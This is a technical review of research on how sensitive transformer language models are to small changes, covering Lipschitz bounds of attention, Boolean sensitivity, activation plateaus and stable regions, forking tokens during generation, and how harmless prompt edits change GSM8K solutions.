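Attention can magnify a change in its inputs without limit, even though the softmax inside it never magnifies a change in the scores. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) prove this in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* by finding inputs where the slope is arbitrarily large. The argument is simplest when each token is a single number and V = 1. The score is then a·xᵢ·xⱼ, where a is a nonzero constant that we can take to be positive.

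Set xᵢ = 0. All of position i's scores are now zero, so every token gets the weight 1/n and the output is the plain average of the inputs. Next, move xᵢ up by a tiny amount δ. The score of token j becomes a·δ·xⱼ, which shifts weight toward tokens with large values and away from those with small ones. The farther apart the tokens are, the more weight shifts, and the more each shift moves the average. The slope at xᵢ = 0 is

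∂outputᵢ/∂xᵢ = a·Var(x₁, …, xₙ) + 1/n

where Var is the variance of the inputs. Nothing limits the variance if the inputs can be arbitrarily large, so nothing limits the slope.

Three tokens with the values 0, s and −s show the effect. With a = 1, the slope at the first token is (2s² + 1)/3, which is 1 for s = 1, 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100. For s = 10, moving the first token from 0 to 0.1 moves its output from 0 to about 5.8. The slope grows with the square of s because the other tokens' values affect both the scores and the average.

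Kim and colleagues extend the proof to vectors and show that adding bias terms to the queries and keys doesn't give dot-product attention a Lipschitz constant. They also design an attention mechanism that has one, which scores tokens by distance, but standard language models use dot products.

### Bounded inputs and longer prompts

Real transformers normalize vectors before attention, for example by dividing each one by the root mean square of its entries, which gives them all the same length before a learned rescaling. Every input to attention therefore lies within some radius R of zero, and attention does have a Lipschitz constant on such a bounded set.

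Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, work out how large it can be. For one masked head, they prove

Lip ≤ √3 · ‖V‖ · √(‖A‖²R⁴(n + 1) + n)

where A = KᵀQ/√k and ‖·‖ is the most that a matrix can stretch a vector. With everything else fixed, the bound grows with the square root of the sequence length n. They also show, for attention without a mask, that some inputs really do produce this growth over any realistic range of lengths. In their examples, one token stands apart and all the others give it nearly all their attention. If that token moves by δ, about n outputs each move by about δ, and the combined distance is about √n·δ.

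The growth thus comes largely from summing changes over many positions. An intermediate step in the proof limits the change at any single position to ‖V‖(2‖A‖R² + 1) times the size of the input change, however long the input is. This matters because only the last position produces the next token. The limit is still loose, since Castin and colleagues' measurements of BERT and GPT-2, two early transformers, imply that ‖A‖R² is in the hundreds or more.

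They also measured local Lipschitz constants on passages of 2 to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and news articles. In BERT's attention layers, the constant grew roughly with the fourth root of the length, or by a factor of 2.7 between 2 and 100 tokens. Square-root growth would give a factor of 7. Inputs built to make the constant as large as possible did show square-root growth, using vectors of about the same magnitude as those from real text. But they fed these vectors directly into the layer, and there may be no prompt that produces them.

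GPT-2 was less regular. With random weights, it behaved like BERT on real text, but the adversarial vectors had to be several times longer than real ones to reach square-root growth. In the trained GPT-2, the constant could grow faster than the square root. This is consistent with the theorem, which applies to a fixed R, because GPT-2 learns a separate vector for each position, so the typical size of the attention inputs changed with the length of the text.

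Normalization bounds the inputs to attention, but it can also amplify small changes in its own input. Layer normalization, a common version, subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by √(σ² + ε), where σ² is their variance and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. When the entries are almost equal, the variance is tiny, so the division magnifies small differences. With ε = 0.00001, a common setting, the factor can reach 316. A dense transformer that normalizes before every attention and MLP part therefore has a finite global Lipschitz constant, though it may be very large.

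### The product of layer bounds

The simplest way to bound a whole network is to multiply the bounds of its layers. If one function stretches distances by at most L₁ and the next by at most L₂, the two together stretch them by at most L₁·L₂. For a transformer this quickly gets out of hand. A layer adds its own output to the residual stream, so even if that output never changes faster than the input, the sum can change twice as fast. Thirty-two layers with a constant of 2 each give

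2³² = 4,294,967,296

or about 4.3 billion. If this were the Lipschitz constant from embeddings to logits, a logit margin of 2 would guarantee the top token only against perturbations shorter than about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. Replacing one token with another moves the embedding much farther than that.

A change to the input can grow by the full product of the layers' Lipschitz constants only if each layer stretches most in the direction of the change it receives from the layers before it. For example, if one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse, the product of their constants is 4, but together they leave every vector unchanged.

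Normalization also limits how long such a steep stretch could last. LLaMA 7B has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions. Ignoring the learned rescaling, normalization gives its final vector a length of 64, so two final vectors are at most 128 apart. At an amplification of 4.3 billion, the output would cross that distance while the input moved by 3 × 10⁻⁸. No token swap can be amplified by anything close to that factor from start to finish, although it might cross a very steep boundary along the way. Ordinary edits have much smaller effects, and even the worst of Wolf and colleagues' token splits changed a log-probability by only about 4 nats.

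*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) gives a more extreme example. The researchers kept the weights small throughout training and combined the bounds of all the parts into one for the whole network. For a model with 145 million parameters that predicted text as accurately as an ordinary one, this bound was 10²⁶⁴. Yet on a batch of 393,000 tokens, no activation exceeded 160, compared with a maximum of 148,480 in the ordinary model. The researchers conclude that the network operates far from the worst case. The small activations make this plausible, but they don't measure how much the network amplifies a change in its input.

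Large products of layer bounds are therefore poor evidence that a model is fragile. They only fail to prove that it is stable.

### Sensitivity of functions on bits

Lipschitz constants concern steps of any size, whereas the smallest edit to a text is a whole symbol. Theorists study this case with Boolean functions, which take a string of n bits and return 0 or 1. The sensitivity of a function f at a string x is the number of bits that would change the output if flipped:

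s(f, x) = number of positions i for which f(x) ≠ f(x with bit i flipped)

The average sensitivity is the mean of s(f, x) over all 2ⁿ strings. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes sensitivity as a discrete counterpart of smoothness.

Parity, which records whether the number of ones is odd or even, is as sensitive as a function can be. The string 11010 has three ones, and flipping any of its five bits gives two or four, so parity has a sensitivity of 5 at that string. Parity on n bits has a sensitivity of n at every input string.

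Majority outputs 1 if more than half of the bits are ones. For 11010 the output is 1, and flipping any of the three ones changes it to 0, while flipping a zero has no effect, so the sensitivity is 3. For 11110 the sensitivity is 0, because any single flip still leaves at least three ones. Of the 32 five-bit strings, the 20 with two or three ones have a sensitivity of 3 and the other 12 have a sensitivity of 0, so the average is 60/32, or about 1.9.

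The contrast is sharper on longer strings. With 101 bits, majority has an average sensitivity of about 8, but about 84% of strings have a sensitivity of 0, and the remaining 16%, where the vote is as close as it can be, have a sensitivity of 51.

### Why transformers favor insensitive functions

Bhattamishra and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a sequence one symbol at a time and carries a memory forward. They first tested untrained networks with random weights. A random Boolean function changes its output for about half of all single-bit flips. Both types of network were less sensitive than that, and transformers were less sensitive than LSTMs. The gap between them was wide when the weights were drawn from a broad range and smaller with the starting values that developers normally use.

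The researchers also trained both types of network on 1,000 strings of 40 bits until they had memorized every label. The labels were random, so nothing in the data favored a smooth solution. Sensitivity rose during training in both types, but the transformers still ended up much less sensitive.

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, trace this preference to the way a transformer's output depends on its weights. When attention averages over n positions, flipping one bit moves the average by only about 1/n. To compute parity, the network has to make this small difference change the output completely, either with large weights or by using layer normalization to magnify the difference. Hahn and Rofin prove that parity requires larger weights or more magnification as the strings get longer.

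Strong magnification occurs only where the entries of a vector are almost equal, and a slight change to the weights usually disturbs that balance. A transformer that computes parity is therefore at a steep minimum, where the error is low but rises sharply if the weights move in nearly any direction. Hahn and Rofin show that when the correct outputs are +1 and −1, even a tiny random change to the weights produces an average squared error of nearly 1 or more on long enough strings. A model that always output 0 would do about as well. Training by small steps is unlikely to find such a point, and weights that work for short strings are unlikely to work for long ones.

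Experiments on transformers trained on strings of 4 to 30 bits agree with the theory. In transformers trained to compute parity, small random changes to the weights altered the output more as the strings got longer. The effect was orders of magnitude smaller for majority and for a function that copies the first bit, and it barely grew with length. The proofs cover only the limit of very long inputs, and only transformers without the causal mask that text generators use.

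### What a transformer can compute and what it can learn

Transformers are biased toward insensitive functions, but those with more than one layer can still compute sensitive ones such as parity. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) proves that one layer isn't enough. In a one-layer transformer, each head's output at the last position is a ratio of two linear functions of the bits (for a fixed last bit). The paper uses this to express the final decision through polynomials whose degree doesn't depend on the string's length, n. An earlier theorem limits the average sensitivity of such decisions to about √n, apart from logarithmic factors, while parity has an average sensitivity of n. Earlier work had shown that two layers can compute parity under some unrealistic assumptions, and the paper constructs a four-layer version with ordinary softmax attention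 and a causal mask. Deeper networks therefore have difficulty with parity because it is hard to learn, not because they can't represent it.

Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, study how much of the space of possible weights encodes sensitive functions. They require the model to separate its two answers by a fixed margin, however long the string. If ε in layer normalization is positive, any given transformer fails this requirement on long enough strings for every function that isn't constant, because the effect of one bit shrinks in inverse proportion to string length. If ε is zero, then for long enough strings, almost every random choice of weights still gives a function with many strings of sensitivity 0, meaning that no single bit flip changes the output. Parity has no such strings, so the set of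 weights that compute it at all lengths has zero volume.

The same theorem rules out copying the first bit, since flipping that bit always changes the output. Yet Kövér and colleagues found that transformers learn this function reliably at moderate lengths. They acknowledge that their theorem may apply only to inputs longer than those used in practice. A rough calculation supports this. For a transformer with LLaMA 7B's width and depth, the theorem guarantees about n⁵⁹ strings of sensitivity 0, which is more than the total number of n-bit strings until n reaches about 535. The theorem can't apply below that length, and may apply only well above it. The experiments are therefore better evidence of a bias at practical lengths than the theorem is.

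### Low average sensitivity and extreme inputs

These results make it less surprising that most small edits leave a language model's answer unchanged. They don't guarantee stability for any particular prompt, because a function can have low average sensitivity and still be as sensitive as possible at a few inputs. For example, a function on 1,000-bit strings could output 1 on one in 2,000 strings, no two of which differ by only one bit, and 0 on the rest. Its average sensitivity would be 1, the same as for a function that copies the first bit, but flipping any single bit of one of those rare strings would change the output.

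Transformers learn functions that are uneven in this way. When Kövér and colleagues trained them on majority, the trained models' sensitivities clustered at 0 and at half the string length, as they do for the majority function itself. A model that has learned majority correctly must be extremely sensitive on strings where the vote is close. Likewise, a language model that weighs evidence for and against an answer will have some prompts where almost any relevant change changes its answer.

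These studies also average over random bit strings. People don't write prompts at random, and an attacker deliberately searches for the rare sensitive ones. A token has tens of thousands of possible replacements where a bit has one, so each position offers far more chances to flip the output.

The bias weakens further when a model writes out intermediate steps. Hahn and Rofin trained a transformer to write down the parity of the first bit, then of the first two bits, and so on. Each step depends only on the previous result and one new bit, so its sensitivity stays low however long the string is, and the steep minimum disappears even at lengths around 300. Flipping the first bit still changes every result, so a limit on sensitivity in a single pass through the network does not apply to an answer that takes thousands of passes.

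## Flat regions and sharp boundaries inside the network

Lipschitz bounds limit how steep a transformer can be, but they don't show how steep a trained model is around the activations that real text produces. To measure that, researchers run a prompt partway through the model, replace the residual stream vector at one token position with a slightly different one, and let the remaining layers finish the computation. This change can be as small as they like, unlike a token edit.

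Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, did this with GPT-2 small. They rotated early activations in random directions without changing their length, then compared the model's next-token probabilities with the original ones. The probabilities hardly changed until the angle reached about 40°. When they started from random vectors instead of real activations, they found no such flat stretch. Researchers now call a range of internal perturbations with almost no effect on the output an activation plateau. (Rounding also produces flat steps in a model's output, but those are far smaller and have a different cause.)

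### From one prompt to another in 50 steps

To find out what lies between two plateaus, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved gradually from the activation of one prompt to that of another. Let A and B be the two prompts' activations after the first layer, at the last token. The researchers ran the first prompt but replaced A with a point on the straight line between A and B. If F is the residual stream that comes out of the last layer, the change in output is

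d(α) = ‖F(A) − F(A + α(B − A))‖

where α runs from 0 to 1. They calculated d(α) at 50 evenly spaced values and divided it by d(1), so that every curve starts at 0 and ends at 1.

One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence with "very" replaced by "in". The model, Qwen2-0.5B, continues the first with "quiet" and the second with "a". The curve for this pair is flat, jumps, and is then flat again. Two other pairs that the researchers considered dissimilar have curves of the same shape. The gap between the logits of the two top predictions changes just as abruptly, so the jump is a real switch from one prediction to the other. For similar pairs, such as "She opened the dusty book and a cloud of mist" and the same sentence with "mist" replaced by "dust", the curve is close to a straight line.

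Janiak and colleagues conclude that the residual stream contains stable regions, within which the output stays nearly the same until a sharp transition at the boundary. Similar prompts would lie in the same region and dissimilar ones in different regions. A straight curve doesn't by itself mean that the output barely changed, because each curve is scaled by its own endpoint. The similarity labels are also rough, since a pair ending in "her" and "him" counts as dissimilar while a pair ending in "of" and "in" counts as similar. In larger Qwen2 models the two kinds of pair differed less, perhaps because more capable models make more precise predictions even for similar prompts.

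The researchers then took 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books and measured sharpness by the steepest slope of each curve. A straight line has a slope of 1 everywhere, while a slope of 5 means that a tenth of the path can produce half of the change. Larger models had sharper curves in both families tested, Qwen2 (0.5 to 7 billion parameters) and OLMo (1 and 7 billion). The curves were almost straight in untrained OLMo models and sharpened during training, though the sharpening leveled off earlier in the smaller model. These pairs are less natural than the handpicked ones because only the last position changes, so the path ends with one passage's final activation in the context of the other.

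Sharper curves could mean more regions or sharper borders between the existing ones. Janiak and colleagues mapped the plane through three activations at several stages of training and colored each point by the output it gave. The untrained model's map was a smooth blend of colors. During training, solid areas formed and their borders grew sharper. In some maps, a region also seems to split in two. Larger models don't necessarily flip more often, because flatter regions also leave more small changes without effect.

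Stable regions are much larger than the zones in which a network is exactly linear. If a network's neurons switch on at a threshold, its output is a linear function of the input within each polytope, a zone where no neuron switches. Along the path between two prompts in Qwen2-0.5B, hundreds or thousands of gates in the last layer changed sign, while the output typically jumped once. Janiak and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is indirect, but it suggests that one stable region contains a great many polytopes.

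They saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models but not in Gemma, and they don't explain the exception. It may not apply to every Gemma model or every kind of perturbation, because in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B when they rotated activations instead of moving them along a straight line.

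### How layers build a plateau

Plateaus form gradually across the network's layers. In *Activation plateaus: Where and how they emerge*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) recorded the same kind of curve after each layer of GPT-2 Large. Every layer flattened the plateaus and steepened the boundary between them. The number of layers between the change and the measurement mattered most, although early layers had a somewhat stronger effect than late ones. This agrees with Janiak and colleagues, who found a smoother but still clear jump when they changed activations after the seventh layer of Qwen2-1.5B instead of the first.

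To find the source of the plateaus, Shinkle and Heimersheim held the output of the attention blocks constant along the whole path, which hardly changed the curves. Doing the same to the MLP blocks removed the plateaus completely. Layer normalization doesn't seem necessary for the plateaus, since a version of the model without it had almost the same curves as the original. But that version came from fine-tuning an ordinary GPT-2, and a model trained without normalization from the start might behave differently.

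They also found that the MLPs' Jacobians were largest at the boundary. Each MLP stretches the space there and compresses it on either side, and a mild effect becomes strong when many layers repeat it. Suppose that every layer moves a point at position x between two activations, placed at 0 and 1, to

3x² − 2x³

The slope of this curve never exceeds 1.5, but after five layers a point that started at 0.4 has moved to about 0.03, and one that started at 0.6 has moved to about 0.97. The middle fifth of the path therefore accounts for 94% of the change. At the midpoint, the slopes of the five layers multiply to 1.5⁵, or about 7.6. The product of the layers' maximum slopes greatly overstates how steep a network is at most points, but it equals the true slope at a boundary like this one.

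Plateaus surround the activations that a model produces from text, but artificial vectors often lack them, even when they are statistically similar to real activations. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) built synthetic activations with a sparse autoencoder, which splits an activation into a few learned directions that researchers hope correspond to concepts. The activations they assembled from these directions did not have plateaus like those around real activations.

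Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, extended the comparison to Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. They drew circles through pairs of activations and measured how fast the output of a block of layers changed along each circle. The output changed slowly near each real activation and quickly between the two, forming a barrier that pairs of synthetic activations lacked. The probability that a randomly chosen real pair had a higher barrier than a randomly chosen synthetic pair (the AUROC) was 0.94 to 0.996.

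Finlayson and colleagues interpret these zones as basins that pull disturbed activations back toward states that produce coherent text, and they suggest that steering vectors work by pushing activations from one basin into another. At least some of the findings have a simpler explanation. A reader commenting on Heimersheim and Mendel's report pointed out that many slightly different inputs require the same output, so any model that predicts well should be insensitive to small changes around real activations. Heimersheim replied that some form of error correction still seemed necessary. He had also warned in the report that the plateaus might show only that GPT-2 behaves oddly on unfamiliar activations.

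### Testing for feature-specific error correction

The error-correction hypothesis comes from a theory about how networks store concepts. Many researchers think that a language model represents features, such as "this text is French" or "the speaker is female", as directions in activation space, and that it has more features than dimensions, an arrangement known as superposition. The directions can't all be perpendicular, so each active feature produces a faint false signal along many others. The network has to suppress these false signals without suppressing the real ones. It should therefore respond more strongly to a change in activations along one feature's direction than to an equally large change spread over several.

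Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this prediction. They rotated an activation a by an angle α toward a direction d while keeping its length the same:

a(α) = cos(α)·a + sin(α)·‖a‖·d⊥/‖d⊥‖

where d⊥ is the part of d perpendicular to a. They did this at the second layer and measured how far the residual stream moved at the second-to-last layer, taking the median over 30 short prompts. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest angle at which this movement exceeds a threshold. For each pair of directions, they set the threshold at half the largest response to the less responsive one. The angle therefore marks a point well up the slope and not the edge of the plateau, but thresholds half and twice as high gave the same overall result.

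They then rotated activations toward mixtures of two directions. Let α₁ and α₂ be the plateau-breaking angles for the pure directions, and let φ set the proportions of the mixture, from 0° for the first direction alone to 90° for the second. The researchers fitted the exponent p in

(sin α · cos φ / sin α₁)ᵖ + (sin α · sin φ / sin α₂)ᵖ = 1

where α is the plateau-breaking angle for the mixture. With p = 2 this is the equation of an ellipse. A mixture then breaks the plateau as easily as a pure direction, after adjusting for how sensitive each direction is. With p above 2 the ellipse bulges toward a rectangle, and mixtures need a larger rotation.

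A quadratic response would also give an exponent of 2. Such a response can single out at most as many independent directions as the space has dimensions, which is too few for superposition. An exponent above 2 removes this limit.

| Type of direction | Mean exponent | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 |
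| Differences of random activations | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 |
| PCA | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 |

Contrastive directions are average differences in activations between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". The 33 in the study covered concepts, natural languages and programming languages. MELBO searches for directions with the largest effect on later layers. Its result is weaker evidence because the search favors directions that are more sensitive than their neighbors. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which activations vary most, whether or not these correspond to concepts.

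Differences of random activations are the most important control. In 2024, Heimersheim and Mendel reported that GPT-2 was more sensitive to pushes toward other real activations than to random pushes, but Heimersheim later thought a baseline effect might explain much of the gap. The new control is an averaged difference, like a contrastive direction, except that the paired prompts have no concept in common. Its exponent was close to 2.

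The effect is consistent but small. For an equal mixture of two equally sensitive directions, the equation gives

sin α = 2^(1/2 − 1/p) · sin α₁

With p = 2.3, the median for contrastive directions, the sine of the angle has to be only about 5% larger than for a pure direction. If each feature had an independent threshold, it would have to be 41% larger. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that imperfect feature directions lower the measured exponent. In a small artificial network with known features, exponents were 3 to 3.4 for the true directions and 2.3 to 2.6 for moderately misaligned ones. That network has two layers and an unusual activation function, so the result shows that misalignment can lower the exponent, but not by how much it does so in a language model.

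The contrastive result held in five other models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. It is good evidence that networks treat some meaningful directions differently from their mixtures, but weaker evidence that this difference serves to correct errors. The researchers acknowledge that plateaus could also come from learned robustness, or from a mechanism that returns activations to a curved surface where they normally lie. In preliminary experiments, they found directions with high exponents that didn't otherwise behave like features.

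### The Taylor bound and the drift of paraphrases

Liu and Chu's results on reworded prompts seem to show the opposite. Their bound, the length of the gradient times the distance between the two wordings' activations, rose across the layers of the models they tested. The gradient shrank in later layers, but the distance grew enough to outweigh this. Liu and Chu conclude that language models move prompts with the same meaning further apart. They contrast this with ResNet-101, an image classifier whose middle layers brought pictures of the same class closer together.

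The comparison uses two different measures of distance. For ResNet, they first scaled every vector to length 1, so only the angles mattered. For language models, they used the raw distance, which also depends on how long the vectors are. Two vectors of length r at an angle θ are

2r · sin(θ/2)

apart, and Finlayson and colleagues found that real activations generally get longer from layer to layer. Even modest growth adds up. At 4.5% per layer, vectors become about eight times as long over 48 layers, and so does the distance between two vectors whose angle stays the same. The distance of about 70 that Liu and Chu measured in Llama 3.2-3B would fit two vectors of length 157 with a cosine similarity of 0.9, which most people would call close.

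Studies that don't rely on raw distance suggest that paraphrases become more similar in the middle layers and then separate again. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) reports that the similarity between paraphrases is low in early layers and high in the middle ones, while randomly paired sentences have a similarity of zero throughout. Li and colleagues found a comparable pattern when they rewrote program code without changing its meaning. The cosine similarity of the activations was usually high in the middle layers and dropped at the last one, but for some spacing changes it was low even in the middle.

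Some of the distance may also be appropriate. Liu and Chu's twelve templates ask the same question, but some end with "Answer:", some with the last answer option, and some with an instruction to reply with a letter. Liu and Chu compare activations at the last token, where the model predicts the next token. A letter is the obvious continuation after "Answer:" but not after a list of options. These different endings could also explain much of their finding that the template usually affects the logits more than the question does.

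A more serious problem is that the bound leaves out the remainder. If the second derivative along the line between the two activations is a constant c, and the activations are a distance D apart, the missing term is ½ · c · D². At a distance of 70 this is 2,450c, so a curvature of only 0.0004 changes the log probability by about 1, which multiplies or divides the probability by 2.7. At the center of a plateau, the gradient is close to zero, so the formula allows almost no change, however far away the second prompt is. In the five-layer example above, the slope at 0 is exactly zero, yet moving to 1 changes the output completely. The formula is therefore only an estimate, which can be too high or too low. It should work better in late layers, because fewer layers remain to add curvature.

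Liu and Chu found that, within each model family, models with a larger average bound scored higher on an existing measure of prompt sensitivity. But each family contained only two or three models, too few to establish a trend. They also ran a model on one wording of a prompt while replacing its activation at a chosen layer with the activation from the other wording. In Qwen1.5-4B, this reduced the average difference in log probability from 2.49 to 1.66 when done a quarter of the way through the network, to 1.06 halfway through and to 0.73 at three quarters. The difference had to shrink at later layers, because replacing a later activation copies more of the second prompt's computation into the first. The experiment confirms that activations carry the effect of the wording, but it doesn't show that the distance between the two wordings' activations predicts the size of that effect.

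Plateaus and drifting paraphrases are compatible because the experiments change and measure different things. In a plateau experiment, researchers change the activation at one position, hold all other positions fixed, and measure the effect near the end of the network. Liu and Chu reworded whole prompts, which changes activations at many positions at once, and measured distances at intermediate layers. Two paraphrases can be far apart and still give nearly the same output if they lie in the same stable region, while a boundary between two close paraphrases can make their outputs differ.

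The effect of a rotation also depends on its direction. A random rotation mostly misses the features the model uses, while a rewording may change them. For most prompts in Gemma-2-9B, rotations toward features such as wealth and gender had larger effects than random rotations of the same size. A plateau of 40° in random directions is therefore weak evidence that a model will tolerate a paraphrase that rotates an activation by 40°. A direct test would move gradually between two paraphrases with the same number of tokens, at every position, and look for a jump. Neither Janiak and colleagues nor Liu and Chu ran this test.

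### Smooth functions on irregular inputs

The same questions apply to the input, where each token has a fixed embedding. Normal text never produces the vectors between these embeddings, but a network can still process them. Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, blended the embeddings of "apples" and "bananas" and tested whether Llama 3 8B would classify the result as red. The probabilities moved smoothly between "yes" and "no" as the blend shifted from one fruit to the other. When the question was whether the blend was a fruit, the model's output was always "yes".

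When the researchers asked for the most common color, the top answer for intermediate blends of apple and banana was "green". The same happened in Gemma 1, Mistral and, in part, Gemma 2. Marro and colleagues infer that these models have a concept of a fruit between apples and bananas that is neither red nor yellow. A simpler possible explanation is that apples and bananas are both sometimes green, so "green" becomes the top answer when the evidence for red and yellow is weak.

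They also gave tokens fractional durations by multiplying each token's attention weight by a number d and rescaling the weights to add up to one. This is the same as adding ln d to the token's attention score. When the prompt contained four copies of "apple", shortening them made Llama 3 count three, then two, then one. This is less surprising given that four copies at half weight receive as much total attention as two full ones. Across 200 counting tasks, the models gave on average 190% more distinct answers than simply counting the tokens would have produced.

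The proof by Nikolaou and colleagues implies that a transformer's output must change continuously between embeddings, so the smooth transitions are expected. Marro and colleagues also found that the outputs in between make sense, although the model never received such inputs in training. Their results are compatible with sharp boundaries, because a continuous curve can still be very steep.

A model can behave smoothly between tokens even if the token embeddings themselves don't form a smooth surface. Robinson and colleagues tested for such a surface by counting the embeddings within a distance r of a token. If the surface is smooth and has d dimensions, the count should grow roughly in proportion to rᵈ, which is a straight line with slope d on logarithmic scales. A significant change of slope is evidence against a smooth surface. They also tested for a looser structure, a fiber bundle, in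 which the slope may fall at larger distances but may not rise.

| Model | Tokens | Fail the surface test | Fail the looser test at small / large distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 12 / 7 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0 / 1 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 1 / 2 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 / 0 |

Only about one token in a thousand fails the surface test. Robinson and colleagues used a significance level of 0.001, at which separate tests of every token would produce about 50 false alarms in GPT-2 and 32 in Mistral. But the p-values they report account for multiple testing, and the smallest, at 3 × 10⁻⁷ or less in every model, are too small to be chance, so at least some of the irregularities are real. The other tokens may also have irregularities that the test didn't detect.

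A surface can also fail the test because it is strongly curved, without having a corner or a break. Slopes are also hard to interpret in high dimensions. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, show that common estimates of dimension, which also rely on distances between neighbors, fall far below the true value when that value is large. Robinson and colleagues' test may be less vulnerable to this bias because they look for changes in slope rather than relying on its exact value, but the bias is still a reason for caution.

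Their theory predicts that irregularities in the input space can persist in a model's output. For a typical transformer with Mistral's dimensions, 97 output tokens would be enough to preserve the shape of the input space, including any corners. But the preserved shape could be arbitrarily small, so an irregularity could make too little difference to change any token. The tests also measure how tokens are arranged, not whether the function the network computes is continuous. A function can be smooth even when its inputs are irregularly spaced.

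## How one changed token or rounding error alters a whole answer

A stable region or a sharp boundary affects a single pass through the network, which produces one token. A written answer takes hundreds or thousands of passes, and each chosen token becomes part of the input to later passes. If two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny change can switch which one the model chooses, and the model then continues a different text.

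Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, give the example of a model that answers "Who is the current British head of state?" by first stating the year. Suppose that after "The current year is" it gives "2024" a probability of 51% and "2021" a probability of 49%. Suppose also that it names King Charles 98% of the time after "2024" and Queen Elizabeth 98% of the time after "2021". Before it writes the year, the chance that the answer will be King Charles is

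0.51 × 0.98 + 0.49 × 0.02 ≈ 0.51

The model has a 98% chance of naming King Charles after it writes "2024" and a 2% chance after it writes "2021". Under greedy decoding, an edit that moves two percentage points of probability from "2024" to "2021" changes the answer from King Charles to Queen Elizabeth. The name has a probability of 98% either way, so the model's confidence in it doesn't show how close the choice of year was.

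### Forking tokens

Bigelow and colleagues call a token like the year a forking token, and they developed forking-path analysis to find such tokens. They first generate one answer, the base path. At each position t, they take every reasonably probable next token w, make the model continue from it many times, and record the final answers. If oₜ,w is the distribution of final answers after token w, the distribution at position t is

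oₜ = Σ p(w) · oₜ,w, over all tokens w tried at position t

A sudden change in oₜ from one position to the next marks a fork. In GPT-3.5's answers to seven sets of test questions, the researchers found many forks, some at punctuation marks or spaces. In one answer, the correct name, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome until the 34th token, when nearly all the probability moved to a wrong name, Mia Sara.

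A short calculation shows where such jumps can occur. Let p be the probability of the next token on the base path, q₁ the chance of a particular final answer after that token, and q₂ its average chance after the alternatives. Before the choice, the chance of that answer is p·q₁ + (1 − p)·q₂, so writing the token changes it by

(1 − p)(q₁ − q₂)

When a model generates a token that had probability p, the chance of any given final answer changes by at most 1 − p. A token with a probability of 95% can therefore shift that chance by at most 5 percentage points, so large jumps along the base path occur only where the next token was uncertain. An improbable alternative can still change the answer completely on the rare occasions when sampling picks it.

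Forks are rarer than the first analyses suggested. With 20 continuations, an estimated chance of 50% has a standard error of 11 points, so the estimates jump around from token to token even if the true chance stays the same. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) sampled 200 continuations per alternative for 100 multiple-choice questions, at every token for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and at every sentence for a reasoning model of the same size. Most of the jitter disappeared, and the estimates stayed flat or drifted slowly, with sharp changes at only a few points. Neither study covers the largest models or very long answers.

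The tokens where an answer forks often look unimportant. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) gives an example from Llama-3.2-3B's solutions to a GSM8K problem about a birthday party. After "There are 4 friends", the model's top-ranked next token is a comma, and the solution that follows leaves out the host. If the next word is "invited", which the model ranks second or third, the solution counts the host and is correct.

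Modenbach (2026), in *A geometric relation of the error introduced by sampling*, searched chess analyses by models with 24 and 32 billion parameters for places where changing one token changed the recommended move. He swapped the two most probable tokens at one token position after another and collected 4,000 such places. In one case, "Let's analyze the position" became "Let's analyze the step", and the recommendation changed from a pawn move to a knight move. Because he kept only the swaps that changed the move, the collection doesn't show how often a swap does so.

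### From an edited prompt to a different solution

Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, tested how harmless edits affect solutions to 677 GSM8K problems. They changed the characters' names in 341 problems and the format of the numbers in 336, for example from "$5" to "5 dollars". Three models attempted both versions with greedy decoding. The table shows how often a model solved the original but not the edited version.

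| Model | Changed names | Changed number format | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27.3% | 63.1% | 45.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.5% | 43.8% | 33.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.2% | 39.6% | 28.8% |

The rates for number formats are surprisingly high. They imply that Mistral-7B solved at least 63% of the original problems and at most 37% of the reformatted ones, a larger loss than Zhu and colleagues found for typos in a tenth of the words. Part of the loss could come from scoring, because a model that has read "5 dollars" may answer "18 dollars", which a strict scorer expecting "18" would reject. Scoring is less likely to have affected the rates for changed names, but they leave out wrong answers that the edit corrected, so they don't show how much overall accuracy fell.

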